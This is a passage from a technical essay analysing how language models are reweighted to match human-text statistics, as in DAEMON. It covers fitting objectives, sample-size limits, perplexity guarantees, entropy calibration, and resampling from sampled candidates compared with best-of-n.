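| SEQ-REP-4, Wikipedia | 0.48 | 21% |
| Information content, Wikipedia | 23.2 | 0.43% |
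| Coherence, Wikipedia | 62.3 | 0.16% |

After squaring, a miss on Wikipedia's 4-gram repetition (SEQ-REP-4) counts almost 17,000 times as much as an equal miss on coherence. When the search can't meet every target, it will therefore move coherence one point further from its target to bring repetition 0.01 points closer.

The stopping rule also requires more precision than the data provide. With nine metrics, an overall error of 0.001 limits the relative error of any one metric to 0.003, which for SEQ-REP-4 is 0.0014 points. In a text with 200 4-grams, one duplicate adds 0.5 points to that text's score and 0.001 to the average of 512 texts. So the fit can match the target to within one or two repeated 4-grams in the whole development set.

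The relative error is undefined when the target is zero. Smith and colleagues, for example, score stories −1 if the main character is male, 0 if ambiguous and 1 if female, and aim for an average of 0.

Smith and colleagues fit their coefficients with a different objective, the dual, which follows from the Lagrangian L of the projection problem. For the reweighted model with coefficients μ,

log(q(x)/p(x)) = −μ·f(x) − log Z(μ)

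When we substitute this into L, the terms containing f cancel and leave

G(μ) = −μ·F − log Z(μ)

The task is now to maximise G. For any μ, G(μ) is no larger than the divergence D(q||p) of any distribution q that meets the constraints, and the maximum of G equals the smallest such divergence. In the looping example, G(ln 6) = −0.179 + 0.405 = 0.226 nats, which is the divergence found earlier by splitting the texts into two groups. In practice, the average weight in the sample replaces Z.

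The slope of G has a simple form. The derivative of log Z with respect to μ_k is minus the average of f_k under the reweighted model, so

∂G/∂μ_k = F̂_k − F_k

If the weighted average is above its target, the coefficient rises and pushes the average down. Differentiating once more gives the curvature,

∂²G/∂μ_j∂μ_k = −Cov(f_j, f_k)

where the covariance is that of the metrics under the reweighted sample. No combination of metrics can have a negative variance, so G never curves upwards, and any peak that an optimiser finds is the highest one. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to choose its step, goes from 0 to 1.25, 1.70 and 1.79 in the looping example and has then essentially arrived.

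The other two objectives have no such guarantee. The slope of the squared error is

∂S/∂μ_k = −2 Σ_j (F̂_j − F_j) Cov(f_j, f_k)

The gradient of the squared error contains the same gap between average and target as the gradient of the dual, but multiplied by a covariance that nearly vanishes when a few similar texts hold all the weight. If the looping example starts at μ = 10, looping texts have almost no weight. The slope of the dual then has a magnitude of about 0.1 and points back toward the solution, while the slope of the squared error is about 0.000006. Relative error is flat in the same regions.

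Drawing the starting coefficients from a standard normal distribution risks starting where the slope is tiny, because with a coefficient of 1, two texts that differ by 10 points of coherence differ in weight by a factor of 22,000. These runs probably converged anyway because Adam takes steps of ordinary size even where the slope is tiny. Still, the dual seems the better objective. A developer who cares about relative precision can maximise the dual and use the relative error to decide when to stop.

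### Targets the sample cannot reach

All the weights are positive, so a weighted average lies within the range of the sampled scores. With one metric, the target has to fall strictly between the lowest and highest scores in the sample. With several, it has to lie inside the convex hull of the sampled score lists, the region that mixtures of them can reach. Smith and colleagues state this condition and a second one, that no metric in the sample is a fixed linear combination of the others. Linear programming can check the first condition before fitting.

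Ten texts sampled from a model that loops 40% of the time have a 0.6% chance of containing no loops. If that happens, F̂ is 0 for every μ and the 10% target is out of reach, although reweighting the base model could easily meet it. The relative error is then 1 for every μ, so its gradient is zero and μ never leaves its starting value. The dual instead becomes G(μ) = −0.1μ, which grows without limit as μ falls. Because the sample's loop rate is below the target, the optimiser keeps lowering μ to give looping texts more weight, and the resulting model would loop almost all the time.

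With hundreds of texts, this is a problem only for rare features. For example, a fault that appears in one in a thousand machine texts has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512.

An error that stalls or a coefficient that keeps growing may therefore mean that the sample is bad. But a coefficient also grows towards infinity when its constraint must hold for every text.

### When a few texts carry the weight

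A target can be within reach and still leave the fit resting on very few texts. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted texts that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the sample with four loops in ten, four weights are 1/6 and six are 1. Their sum is 6.67 and the sum of their squares is 6.11, so n_eff = 6.67²/6.11 ≈ 7.3. Reweighting therefore reduces the effective sample size by about 2.7 texts.

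The fitting error does not reflect this problem, because two texts, one below the target and one above, are enough to match a single target exactly, however unrepresentative they are. The effective sample size can also mislead, because it only counts texts that are in the sample. If none of the ten texts is a loop, all weights are equal and n_eff is 10, its maximum, but the sample contains no information about how to weight a loop.

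For a metric whose scores follow a bell curve, moving the average by d standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to a fraction exp(−d²) of the original. In the earlier example of information content, the average had to fall from 30 to 23 with a standard deviation of 10, so d = 0.7 and the effective sample size falls from 512 texts to 314. These fractions multiply when metrics are independent, so nine independent metrics each needing this shift would reduce it to about six. DAEMON's metrics overlap heavily, so the real loss should be smaller, but it's worth computing before trusting the coefficients.

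The same multiplication limits how many constraints a sample can support. Smith and colleagues tested this with a simulated model that has k independent yes/no features, each present half the time, and set the target for each feature at 80%. With 100,000 samples, the fit worked well for fewer than 10 constraints, but beyond about 30 the sample problem usually had no solution.

At the exact solution, each feature multiplies a sample's weight by 1.6 if present and 0.4 if absent. The average of the squared factors is 1.36, so every added constraint divides the effective sample size by 1.36. The effective size of 100,000 samples is therefore about 4,600 with 10 constraints and only 10 with 30. Adding constraints also makes the targets less likely to lie in the convex hull of the samples. With 30 features, the targets require an average of 24 features per sample, and only about 70 of the 100,000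 samples would have at least that many. With 50 features, they require an average of 40, and only about one sample would have at least that many.

The limit of 30 constraints depends on how far the targets are from the base model. If each feature only had to rise from 50% to 55%, the 100,000 samples would still be worth about 74,000 at 30 constraints. The limit can be lower in a real application. When Smith and colleagues fitted a protein-design model to the structural statistics of natural proteins, they had to cut the constraints from 99 to 15 to find a solution with 2,500 samples.

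### Uncertain coefficients and uncertain targets

Even a healthy fit would come out somewhat differently with another sample. For one yes/no feature with base share b, Smith and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of the fitted coefficient, which gives a standard error of

1 / √(N b(1 − b))

With b = 0.4 and 512 texts, the standard error of μ is 0.09, so μ would typically land between 1.70 and 1.88. The curvature near the solution is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the change in the looping share per unit of μ, so the true looping share would typically be within 0.8 percentage points of 10%. For a feature with a base share of 1%, the same number of texts gives a standard error of 0.44 for the coefficient.

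The targets have sampling error too. If 10% of human texts loop, the share in a sample of 512 has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This is larger than the error from the machine texts, and drawing more machine texts does not reduce it. The combined standard error is about 1.6 points. A developer with a large computing budget but few human texts will soon be able to reduce the error only by collecting more human texts.

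Overlapping metrics make the coefficients much less certain. Near μ = 0, if two metrics have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each coefficient is about 50 times what it would be without the correlation. The fit then usually gives two large coefficients whose effects nearly cancel and which change together from one sample to the next. DAEMON is prone to this because it constrains diversity as well as the three sequence-repetition scores from which diversity is computed. The reweighted model, however, changes much less than the coefficients do.

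When constraints overlap, adding a new one also changes the old coefficients. Suppose 40% of texts loop, and so repeat some 4-gram, and another 20% repeat a 4-gram without looping. The loop constraint alone requires μ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and leaves 40% of texts with a repeated 4-gram. Adding a target of 25% for repeated 4-grams introduces a coefficient of ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 and lowers the loop coefficient to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because looping texts now incur both penalties.

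Khalifa and colleagues write that when constraints are added one at a time, the existing coefficients can be reused directly. This is true if they are the starting point for a search that adjusts all the coefficients. Freezing them and fitting only the new coefficient would cause the earlier constraints to miss their targets.

Algorithm 1 introduces another error by pooling texts with different prefixes. It divides by a single sum of weights over all N texts, so it solves the projection over whole texts. DAEMON normalises each prefix separately at generation time, so the pooled coefficients can miss the target, as in the earlier case where 20% of the output looped instead of 10%. Finding the right coefficients requires sampling several continuations for each prefix and normalising the weights within each group. One continuation per prefix is not enough, because its normalised weight is always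 1 whatever the coefficients are.

### Inequality constraints

So far every target has been an exact value, but a developer may instead want to set a limit, such as at most 10% of texts looping. The constraint is then Σ q(x) f(x) ≤ F, and the only change to the solution is that the coefficient can't be negative.

Suppose there is a single metric with an upper limit on its average. If the base model already respects the limit, the closest distribution is the base model itself, so μ = 0. If the base model exceeds the limit, the closest distribution has an average exactly at the limit, and μ must be positive to lower the average. A lower limit requires μ ≤ 0 instead. With several metrics, each coefficient is zero unless the average of its metric is exactly at its limit.

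In the looping example, a ceiling of 10% gives the same μ = 1.79 as before. A ceiling of 50% gives μ = 0, whereas an exact target of 50% would give μ = −0.41 and make the model loop more. The only change to solving the dual is that the program sets any coefficient with a forbidden sign to zero after each step. The relative error would have to be redefined to ignore averages that are within their limits.

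Limits can also express uncertainty about a target. If an average may fall anywhere between F − ε and F + ε, it has an upper and a lower limit, each with its own coefficient. Writing μ for the difference between the two, the dual becomes

G(μ) = −μ·F − log Z(μ) − ε Σ |μ_k|

The last term penalizes the size of every coefficient. It tends to set the coefficients of redundant metrics to zero, and it prevents the search from adjusting coefficients to remove differences smaller than ε. For the loop rate, the standard error of 1.3 percentage points would be a natural choice of ε.

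Limits and tolerances do not make up for missing data. If none of the ten sampled texts loops, the sample already satisfies a 10% ceiling on looping, so the fit returns μ = 0 without warning and the model still loops 40% of the time.

Ji and colleagues list inequality constraints as future work for DAEMON. Smith and colleagues cite two applications outside language. One fine-tunes diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, while limiting the average of a statistic. The other fits a maximum entropy model of protein sequences seven amino acids long and requires their expected fitness to exceed a threshold.

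## Why the projection lowers the loss on human text

If the projection's targets are the true human averages, its loss on human text is lower than the base model's by exactly D(q||p), the divergence of the projection q from the base model p. Other ways of matching the nine averages could easily make a model worse at predicting human text. For example, a decoder that reaches a 10% looping rate by discarding half of the ordinary texts gives zero probability to things people write, so its loss on human text is infinite.

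### The Pythagorean identity

Write p_d for the distribution of human text, p for the base model and q for the projection. The three are related by

D(p_d||p) = D(p_d||q) + D(q||p)

Khalifa and colleagues, following Csiszár and Shields, state this for every distribution that meets the constraints, including p_d. If we treat the divergence as a squared distance, the three distributions form a right triangle with the right angle at q, which explains the name.

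The proof is short when the coefficients are finite. The reweighted model satisfies

log(q(x)/p(x)) = −μ·f(x) − log Z

The average of the right-hand side depends only on the average metrics. These are F for human texts and also F for texts drawn from q, so the left-hand side has the same average over both:

Σ p_d(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The right side is D(q||p) by definition. The left side is D(p_d||p) − D(p_d||q), because log(q/p) = log(p_d/p) − log(p_d/q). Rearranging gives the identity.

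A model's loss on human text is its divergence from p_d plus the entropy of p_d. The entropy is the same for every model, so replacing p with q lowers the loss per text by as much as it lowers the divergence, which is D(q||p). The remaining divergence, D(p_d||q), comes from all the differences from human text that the metrics don't capture.

In the looping example, the projection multiplies the probability of each looping text by 1/4 and that of every other text by 3/2. The loss rises by ln 4 = 1.386 nats on the 10% of human texts that loop and falls by ln 1.5 = 0.405 nats on the other 90%. On average, the loss falls by 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226 nats per text, which is the divergence found earlier. The projection is therefore guaranteed to lower the average loss on human text, but not the loss on every text.

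Spread over 256 tokens, 0.226 nats is about 0.0009 nats per token, which lowers a perplexity of 20 to 19.98. Correcting a fault that any reader would notice therefore barely changes the perplexity.

The same algebra gives the loss for coefficients that don't meet the targets. For any μ, the reweighted model's loss on human text is the base model's loss minus −μ·F − log Z(μ), which is the dual G(μ). Maximising the dual therefore means choosing the coefficients that predict human text best. Braverman and colleagues prove their version of the guarantee this way for a single metric. They choose the coefficient with the lowest loss and observe that the slope there can be zero only if the two averages agree. They also show that the loss per text falls by at least

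(gap between the averages)² / (2σ²)

where σ² is an upper limit on the metric's variance under the reweighted models. In the looping example the gap is 0.3 and the variance of a yes/no feature never exceeds 0.25, so the bound is 0.18 nats, a little below the true 0.226.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reverses the argument to show that if a model has the lowest loss possible for its size, no program that looks at k tokens at a time can tell its text from human text noticeably better than chance. If one could, reweighting the model with that program's output would lower the loss. By this reasoning, a measurable gap between model and human text in an average metric is evidence that training did not reach the lowest possible loss.

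### DAEMON's own proof

Ji and colleagues prove the result without using the exponential formula. They consider the mixtures

p_α = (1 − α) q + α p_d

All of these meet the constraints, because q and p_d both do. As α increases from zero, D(p_α||p) changes at the rate

(loss of p on human text) − (loss of q on human text) − D(q||p)

This rate can't be negative, since q has the smallest divergence of all distributions that meet the constraints. If q gave zero probability to a text that people write, the rate would be minus infinity, so q must give every such text a positive probability, which is the first claim of their Proposition 2.

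The proof of the second claim takes α slightly below zero, which moves p_α away from p_d. If p_α is still a valid distribution, it also meets the constraints and can't have a smaller divergence than q. The rate therefore can't be positive either, so it is zero, and the loss falls by exactly D(q||p).

This argument also covers targets that no finite coefficient can reach. For example, if people never wrote loops, the target rate would be zero, and the loss on every human text would fall by 0.511 nats. The step to negative α requires an upper limit on the ratio p_d(x)/q(x), which a maximum text length ensures by making the number of texts finite.

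### What the guarantee requires

The base model must be able to produce every text that people write. Neural models normally can, but truncating one, for example with top-k sampling, gives some of those texts zero probability. The loss on human text is then already infinite, and no reweighting can restore the missing texts.

The coefficients need not be perfect. Near the solution, an error of δ in a single coefficient raises the loss by about ½δ² times the metric's variance. In the looping example, an error of 0.09, the standard error found earlier for 512 texts, raises it by 0.0004 nats. But if μ exceeds about 5.07 in that example, where the correct value is 1.79, the loss is higher than the base model's. At that point fewer than one text in 200 loops, so a developer who aimed for as little looping as possible would have made the model a worse predictor of human text than the base model.

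If the human averages are exact, adding a constraint cannot raise the loss. It leaves fewer distributions to choose from, so the smallest possible D(q||p) stays the same or grows, and the loss falls by the amount of any increase. Ji and colleagues conclude that stronger constraints give a lower perplexity.

The projection can raise the loss if the averages are estimated from a sample. Suppose that 10% of human texts have some feature and the base model already matches this, but the feature appears in 12% of the sample. Fitting to 12% raises the loss by 0.002 nats per text. D(q||p) also rises by 0.002, so a developer who used it to measure the improvement would think the loss had fallen.

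Estimating a constraint's target from N human texts adds about 1/(2N) nats to the loss on average, if human and reweighted scores have similar variances. For a metric whose scores follow a bell curve, correcting an average that is off by d standard deviations lowers the loss by d²/2 nats. A constraint is therefore worth adding, on average, when d is greater than 1/√N. With 512 texts, that threshold is 0.044, and nine constraints would add about 0.009 nats. Rare features are dangerous because a fault that is missing from the sample gets a target of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

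DAEMON reweights each prefix separately, so the relevant divergence is an average over prefixes. In the earlier example of loop-prone prefixes, the correct weight of 1/16 lowers the loss by 0.416 nats per text, while the weight of 1/6 from pooled texts lowers it by 0.370.

The guarantee applies to the projection itself, not to an approximate sampler. A sampler that draws 25 candidates from a distribution and returns one of them can make a text at most 25 times as probable as it was under that distribution. Its loss can therefore be at most ln 25 ≈ 3.2 nats per text lower than the distribution's, however large D(q||p) is.

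### The reported perplexities

Ji and colleagues report lower perplexity for both of their base models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-6.7B. The last two columns show the change in nats, assuming 256 tokens per text.

| Model and text | Base model | Reweighted | Fall per token | Fall per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 23.1 | 22.0 | 0.049 | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, news | 13.9 | 13.1 | 0.059 | 15.2 |
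| OPT-6.7B, Wikipedia | 16.4 | 16.2 | 0.012 | 3.1 |
| OPT-6.7B, news | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.057 | 14.6 |

They observe that the smaller model gains more. That is clear on Wikipedia, but on news the two models gain almost the same amount.

If the guarantee applied, the last column would equal D(q||p), but three of the four values look too large for that. Over texts from the base model, the average of exp(μ·F − μ·f(x)) is exp(μ·F) × Z, which equals exp(−D(q||p)). Because this exponential is at least 1 for any text whose energy is no higher than the human average, such texts can make up at most a share exp(−D(q||p)) of the base model's texts.

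A fit can reach the human average only if its sample contains at least one such text. At 12.5 nats, at most one base-model text in 265,000 qualifies, so a sample of 512 would contain one at most 0.2% of the time (and a sampler would need a similarly large number of candidates). Yet the repeated fits on Wikipedia all converged to nearly the same coefficients. The check depends on text length. With texts of 128 tokens, the divergence would be 6.2 nats, which the check can't rule out.

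The formula in the paper's appendix suggests an explanation. In the notation used here, it computes the loss per token as

[ Σ (−log p(x_i) + E(x_i)) + log Σ p(x_i) exp(−E(x_i)) ] / (total number of tokens)

where both sums run over the N test texts. The second sum stands in for Z, but Z is a sum over all possible texts, and the test texts are a vanishing fraction of those. A 256-token text at a perplexity of 23 has a probability of about e^−800. The second error is that log Z appears only once. Each text's log-probability contains its own −log Z, so the total should contain N log Z.

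The second error largely hides the first, because a single log Z of around −800, divided by the tokens of several hundred texts, changes the result by less than 0.01 nats per token. The result is then essentially the base model's loss plus the average energy of human text, which depends on how the metrics are defined. In the looping example, scoring loops as 1 gives μ = 1.79 and an average human energy of 0.18, so the formula would show the loss rising by about 0.18 nats per text. Scoring the absence of loops as 1 gives μ = −1.79 and an average energy of −1.61, so the formula would show the loss falling by about 1.61. The reweighted model is the same in both cases, and its loss actually falls by 0.226 nats per text.

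The effect could be large with DAEMON's metrics. Human text from Wikipedia has an average coherence of 62.3, so each decrease of 0.1 in the coefficient of coherence would lower the computed loss by 6.2 nats per text, regardless of the true loss.

The formula also uses the base model at the lowered sampling temperature, while Proposition 2 compares the projection with the distribution that it reweights. Changing the temperature alone changes the loss, so the comparison mixes two effects. The code may have computed something sounder than the printed formula, but if it didn't, the reported perplexities are not evidence that the loss fell, though the theorem doesn't depend on them.

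### Estimating the normalising constant

A sound estimate of Z averages exp(−E(x)) over texts drawn from the base model. For DAEMON, this would mean drawing many continuations of each test prefix, averaging exp(−E(x)) over them, and taking the logarithm to estimate log Z for that prefix. The change in loss per text is then the average energy of the human texts plus the average log Z over the prefixes.

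The average of exp(−E) is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm underestimates log Z on average because the logarithm is concave. The estimated loss is therefore too low on average, which makes the reweighted model look better than it is. The bias can be serious when there are few samples and the weights are very uneven.

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, dealt with this by computing estimates that err in opposite directions. Their models have the same form, p(x) exp(−E(x))/Z, but the energy comes from a neural network that they trained to tell human text from the base model's. Let T_n be the logarithm of the average of exp(−E) over n samples. For large n, its expected value is about log Z − c/n for some positive c. The combination

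(2n − 1) T_n − 2(n − 1) T_{n−1}

has an expected value of about log Z + c/n, so the two estimates lie on either side of the true value on average. (Their theorem prints Z where it means log Z.) The bounds hold only once n is large enough, and nothing in the theorem specifies how large that is.

The experiments used prefixes of 120 tokens and continuations of 40, with 100,000 samples for the estimates. On news text, adding an energy network of 125 million parameters lowered a base model's perplexity from 17.57 to between 14.61 and 14.64, a fall in loss of about 7.3 nats per continuation. An ordinary language model with more parameters than the two networks combined reached 15.74. This kind of model can therefore lower the loss substantially, at least with a trained energy.

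Deng and colleagues warn that the estimates may be biased even when the two bounds are nearly equal. They checked the bounds at the last token, where they could compute exact probabilities because Z requires a sum over only the 50,096 tokens in the vocabulary. The bounds agreed closely with the exact values, but earlier positions can't be checked this way because the sum is far larger.

### Calibrating entropy

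Braverman and colleagues apply the projection to one particular metric, a text's surprisal under the base model, f(x) = −log p(x). The factor exp(−μ·f(x)) is then p(x) raised to the power μ, so the reweighted model is

q(x) = p(x)^(1+μ) / Z

If the model's own texts have a lower average log p(x) than human texts, μ is positive and the correction favors more probable texts. At the right μ, human texts and texts from q have the same average log p(x), and therefore the same average log q(x), because log q(x) is a linear function of log p(x). The corrected model's loss on human text then equals the entropy of its own output. Braverman and colleagues call a model with this property calibrated. By the Pythagorean identity, the corrected model's loss on human text is also no higher than the original model's.

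This correction resembles a lower temperature, but it acts on whole texts rather than on each next-token choice. Suppose a text starts with A or B, each with probability 1/2. A has only one possible continuation, while B has eight equally likely ones. Squaring the next-token probabilities and rescaling them changes nothing, because the options at each step are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 1/4 for the A text and 1/256 for each of the eight B texts. After normalisation, A has probability 8/9. The whole-text correction lowers the probability of B from 1/2 to 1/9 because the text that follows B is less predictable.

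The normalising constant again makes the exact method impractical, so Braverman and colleagues look one step ahead. They adjust each token's probability according to the entropy of the next-token distribution that would follow it. They tested this on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Its perplexity on human text was 58.3, and the equivalent value for its own long generations was 93.1. The correction lowered the value for generated text by almost 20 points.

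The problem persists in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured the gap between entropy and loss in four model families, from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions, with 5,000 examples in each setting and up to 1,024 tokens per sample. Over the length of a text, the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the base models' generations kept rising. Ahmed and Singh's worst-case bound allows the gap per token to grow with the square root of the length, even for an accurate model.

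For the two kinds of prose, the gap scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was around −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halved the gap. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. In their simplified model, generation goes off course when it produces a token that appeared only once in training. More data reduces this risk very slowly in prose because it has so many rare words, and faster in code because token frequencies fall off more quickly. They caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

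Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues asked whether a practical amount of computation could calibrate a model without raising its loss, as the whole-text correction does in theory.

Their method adjusts each token's probability according to the future entropy, the entropy of everything that would follow if the model chose that token. A candidate token v has a new probability proportional to

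p(v | context)^(1+α) × exp(−α × future entropy after v)

In the example above, α = 1 gives A a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 1/4 × exp(−ln 8) = 1/32, so the probability of A is again 8/9. In general, this approximates the whole-text correction to first order.

The algorithm works backwards from the last position. At each position it chooses the α that minimises the loss on human text, then trains predictors of the future entropy to use at the position before it. Cao and colleagues prove that the loss is never higher than the original model's, and that the remaining gap per token is small if the predictors are accurate. Poor predictors weaken only the second guarantee, because the algorithm can always choose α = 0, which leaves that position's probabilities unchanged.

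The proof assumes that accurate predictors can be trained in a reasonable time, which the paper does not test. It also requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. With 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, this would mean 50 million predictors, each trained on repeated samples from the model. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that a model can be calibrated without raising its loss.

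## Drawing text by sampling candidates and resampling one

The projection gives a formula for the probability of every text, but users still need a way to sample texts. Correcting the base model's next-token distribution at each step of generation is infeasible because each correction requires an average over every possible continuation.

### Why correcting each token is impractical

Write ψ(x₁ … x_t) for the average of exp(−E) over all the complete texts that the base model might produce from the beginning x₁ … x_t. The reweighted model's next-token probability is

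q(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) = p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) × ψ(x₁ … x_t) / ψ(x₁ … x_{t−1})

Suppose the next token is either A or B, each with probability 1/2. After A, 70% of continuations loop, and after B, 10% do, which makes 40% overall. A looping text has weight 1/6 and any other text has weight 1, so the expected weight ψ is 0.7/6 + 0.3 = 0.417 after A and 0.1/6 + 0.9 = 0.917 after B. Before the choice, ψ is the average of the two, 0.667. The correction therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.417/0.667 = 0.31, well before any loop begins.

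When we multiply these probabilities over all positions, each ψ cancels against the next, leaving p(x) exp(−E(x))/Z. The token-by-token method would therefore be exact if a program could compute ψ. But Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that ψ is as intractable as Z. Producing one text would take about 320 million sampled continuations if we estimated ψ from 25 continuations for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at each of 256 positions.

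Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) face the same obstacle in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They mix several language models with weights that depend on the complete text, so the probability of the first token depends on the last. One of their solutions is sampling-importance-resampling (SIR), which Ji and colleagues also chose for DAEMON.

### Drawing M candidates and keeping one

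SIR generates complete texts first and weights them afterwards. DAEMON's Algorithm 2 takes a prefix, a number of candidates M and a temperature τ:

1. Sample M continuations independently from the proposal, which is the base model at temperature τ.
2. Compute the metrics of each continuation and its weight w = exp(−E).
3. Pick one continuation at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and return it.

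The program never has to compute Z, because step 3 uses only ratios of weights. For now, we set τ to 1, so the proposal is the base model.

With M = 2 in the looping example, neither candidate loops in 36% of cases. In 48% of cases exactly one does, and the program returns it with probability (1/6)/(1/6 + 1) = 1/7. In the other 16% both loop, and it has to return a loop. The looping share is therefore 0.48/7 + 0.16 = 22.9%, well above the 10% target. The share approaches the target as M grows:

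| Candidates | Looping share, SIR | Looping share, best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 10.5% | practically 0 |
| Limit | 10% | 0 |

The last column shows best-of-n sampling, a common method that also draws several candidates but always returns the one with the highest score (here, the lowest energy). It returns a loop only if all the candidates loop. Adding candidates brings SIR closer to a fixed target but keeps pushing best-of-n towards the lowest-energy text.

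Best-of-n also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the coefficients. Dai and Du show that, if no two texts have the same score, best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a text by n × F^(n−1), where F is the probability that a random candidate scores lower. Doubling every coefficient leaves F unchanged, so the method provides no way to target a particular average. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* when best-of-n gives exactly the reweighted distribution. In the notation used here, the energies of the base model's texts must exceed their minimum by an exponentially distributed amount with mean n − 1. For 25 candidates that mean would be 24, which is a very large spread for weights of the form exp(−E).

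### How fast the output approaches the target

Write q_M for the distribution of the text that SIR returns. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same procedure with a reward in place of the negative energy, and derives the exact formula

q_M(x) = p(x) w(x) × average of [ M / (w(x) + w₂ + … + w_M) ]

where w₂ to w_M are the weights of the other M − 1 candidates. As M grows, the mean weight of the candidates settles at Z, and q_M(x) approaches p(x)w(x)/Z, which is q(x).

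Expanding the formula for large M gives the relative error for each text:

(q_M(x) − q(x)) / q(x) ≈ (1 + CV² − q(x)/p(x)) / M

Here CV² is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. In the looping example it is 0.375. The projection multiplies the probability of looping texts by 1/4, and SIR draws them more often than this target by a relative error of about 1.125/M, or 4.5% at M = 25. It draws other texts about 0.5% too rarely. In general, SIR draws a text too rarely if the projection multiplies its probability by more than 1 + CV², and the shortfall grows with that factor.

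Ji and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Skare, Bølviken and Holden that the relative error for each text falls in proportion to 1/M. This rate alone doesn't establish that 25 candidates are enough, because the constant multiplying 1/M can be very large.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* makes the constant explicit for the overall divergence:

D(q||q_M) ≤ ln(1 + CV²/M)

The theorem assumes a finite set of possible texts, independent candidates, and a target defined by reweighting the same distribution that produced the candidates. Capping text length makes the set finite. DAEMON violates the last assumption when it lowers the temperature of the proposal but not of the target.

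If the energies of all texts lie within a range R, the bound is at most sinh²(R/2)/M, which grows roughly as exp(R). M = 25 candidates therefore guarantee 0.1 nats if R is at most ln 11 ≈ 2.4, which means that no text has more than 11 times the weight of another. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nine metrics on scales of up to 100 could easily push R above that limit.

The paper also argues that the 1/M rate for the divergence is the best possible in general, giving as an example a yes/no feature for which the divergence equals CV²/M. The looping example has this form and contradicts the claim. At M = 25 the bound is 0.015 nats, but the true divergence between looping shares of 10% and 10.5% is about 0.00012 nats. The upper bound is correct but often very loose, because the divergence shrinks as 1/M² when errors in the probabilities shrink as 1/M.

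### No text can gain more than a factor of M

SIR can return a text x only if x is among the M candidates, which happens with probability at most M p(x). So q_M(x) ≤ M p(x) for every text, whatever the weights. The divergence D(q_M||p) is the average of ln(q_M(x)/p(x)) over returned texts, so it cannot exceed ln M, which is 3.2 nats for 25 candidates.

A slightly more careful argument lowers the limit to ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.26 nats for 25 candidates. Dai and Du give this maximum for best-of-n, and it also applies to SIR because SIR is equivalent to best-of-n on pairs of text and noise. Suppose a program adds independent Gumbel noise to each candidate's negative energy and returns the candidate with the highest total. It then picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(−E), as SIR does. Discarding the noise afterwards cannot increase the divergence.

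The perplexities the paper reports for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia would put the projection about 10 to 12 nats per text from the base model, depending on the assumed text length. This estimate rests entirely on those figures, and the formula behind them is doubtful. If the estimate were right, resampling from 25 candidates could cover less than a quarter of that distance.

The output's metric scores suggest that the estimate is wrong. With 25 candidates, the average scores of DAEMON's output nearly match those of human text, and the output's distribution is at most 2.26 nats from the proposal. The projection of the proposal is by definition the closest distribution that matches the human averages, so it can't be much further from the proposal than the output is. A temperature of 0.97 moves the proposal only slightly from the base model, so a distance of 10 nats or more is implausible.

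A divergence below the limit doesn't guarantee that SIR can reach the target. Suppose nine independent metrics each follow a bell curve and each average has to move by 0.7 standard deviations. The projection is then 2.2 nats from the base model, just inside the limit. The average energy has to fall by √9 × 0.7 = 2.1 standard deviations, but the lowest of 25 energies is on average 1.97 standard deviations below the mean. Even best-of-25 would therefore miss the targets. SIR would miss them by more, because it doesn't always choose the lowest energy.

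### How many candidates a large correction needs

For large divergences, the required number of candidates is roughly exp(D(q||p)). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved this for estimates of averages from weighted samples. Their theorem concerns the log-ratio ln(q(x)/p(x)) for texts x drawn from q, whose mean is D(q||p). With n = exp(D(q||p) + t) samples, the average error in estimating the mean of a function f is at most

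√(mean of f² under q) × ( e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log-ratio > D(q||p) + t/2) )

If the log-ratio stays close to its mean, a sample size moderately larger than exp(D(q||p)) makes both terms small. Conversely, they prove that with exp(D(q||p) − t) samples, even the estimated average of a function equal to 1 everywhere is very likely to be far too low.

SIR has the same requirement because of the M-fold limit. A typical text from q is about exp(D(q||p)) times as probable under q as under p. If M is much smaller than that, SIR can't give most of these texts their probability under q. SIR would need about 22,000 candidates per returned text if D(q||p) were 10 nats, and about 163,000 if it were 12 nats.

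The rule is not very informative when the divergence is small. In the looping example, exp(0.226) is 1.25, but resampling from two candidates still leaves the looping share at more than twice the target. The soft best-of-n bound is more useful in such cases.

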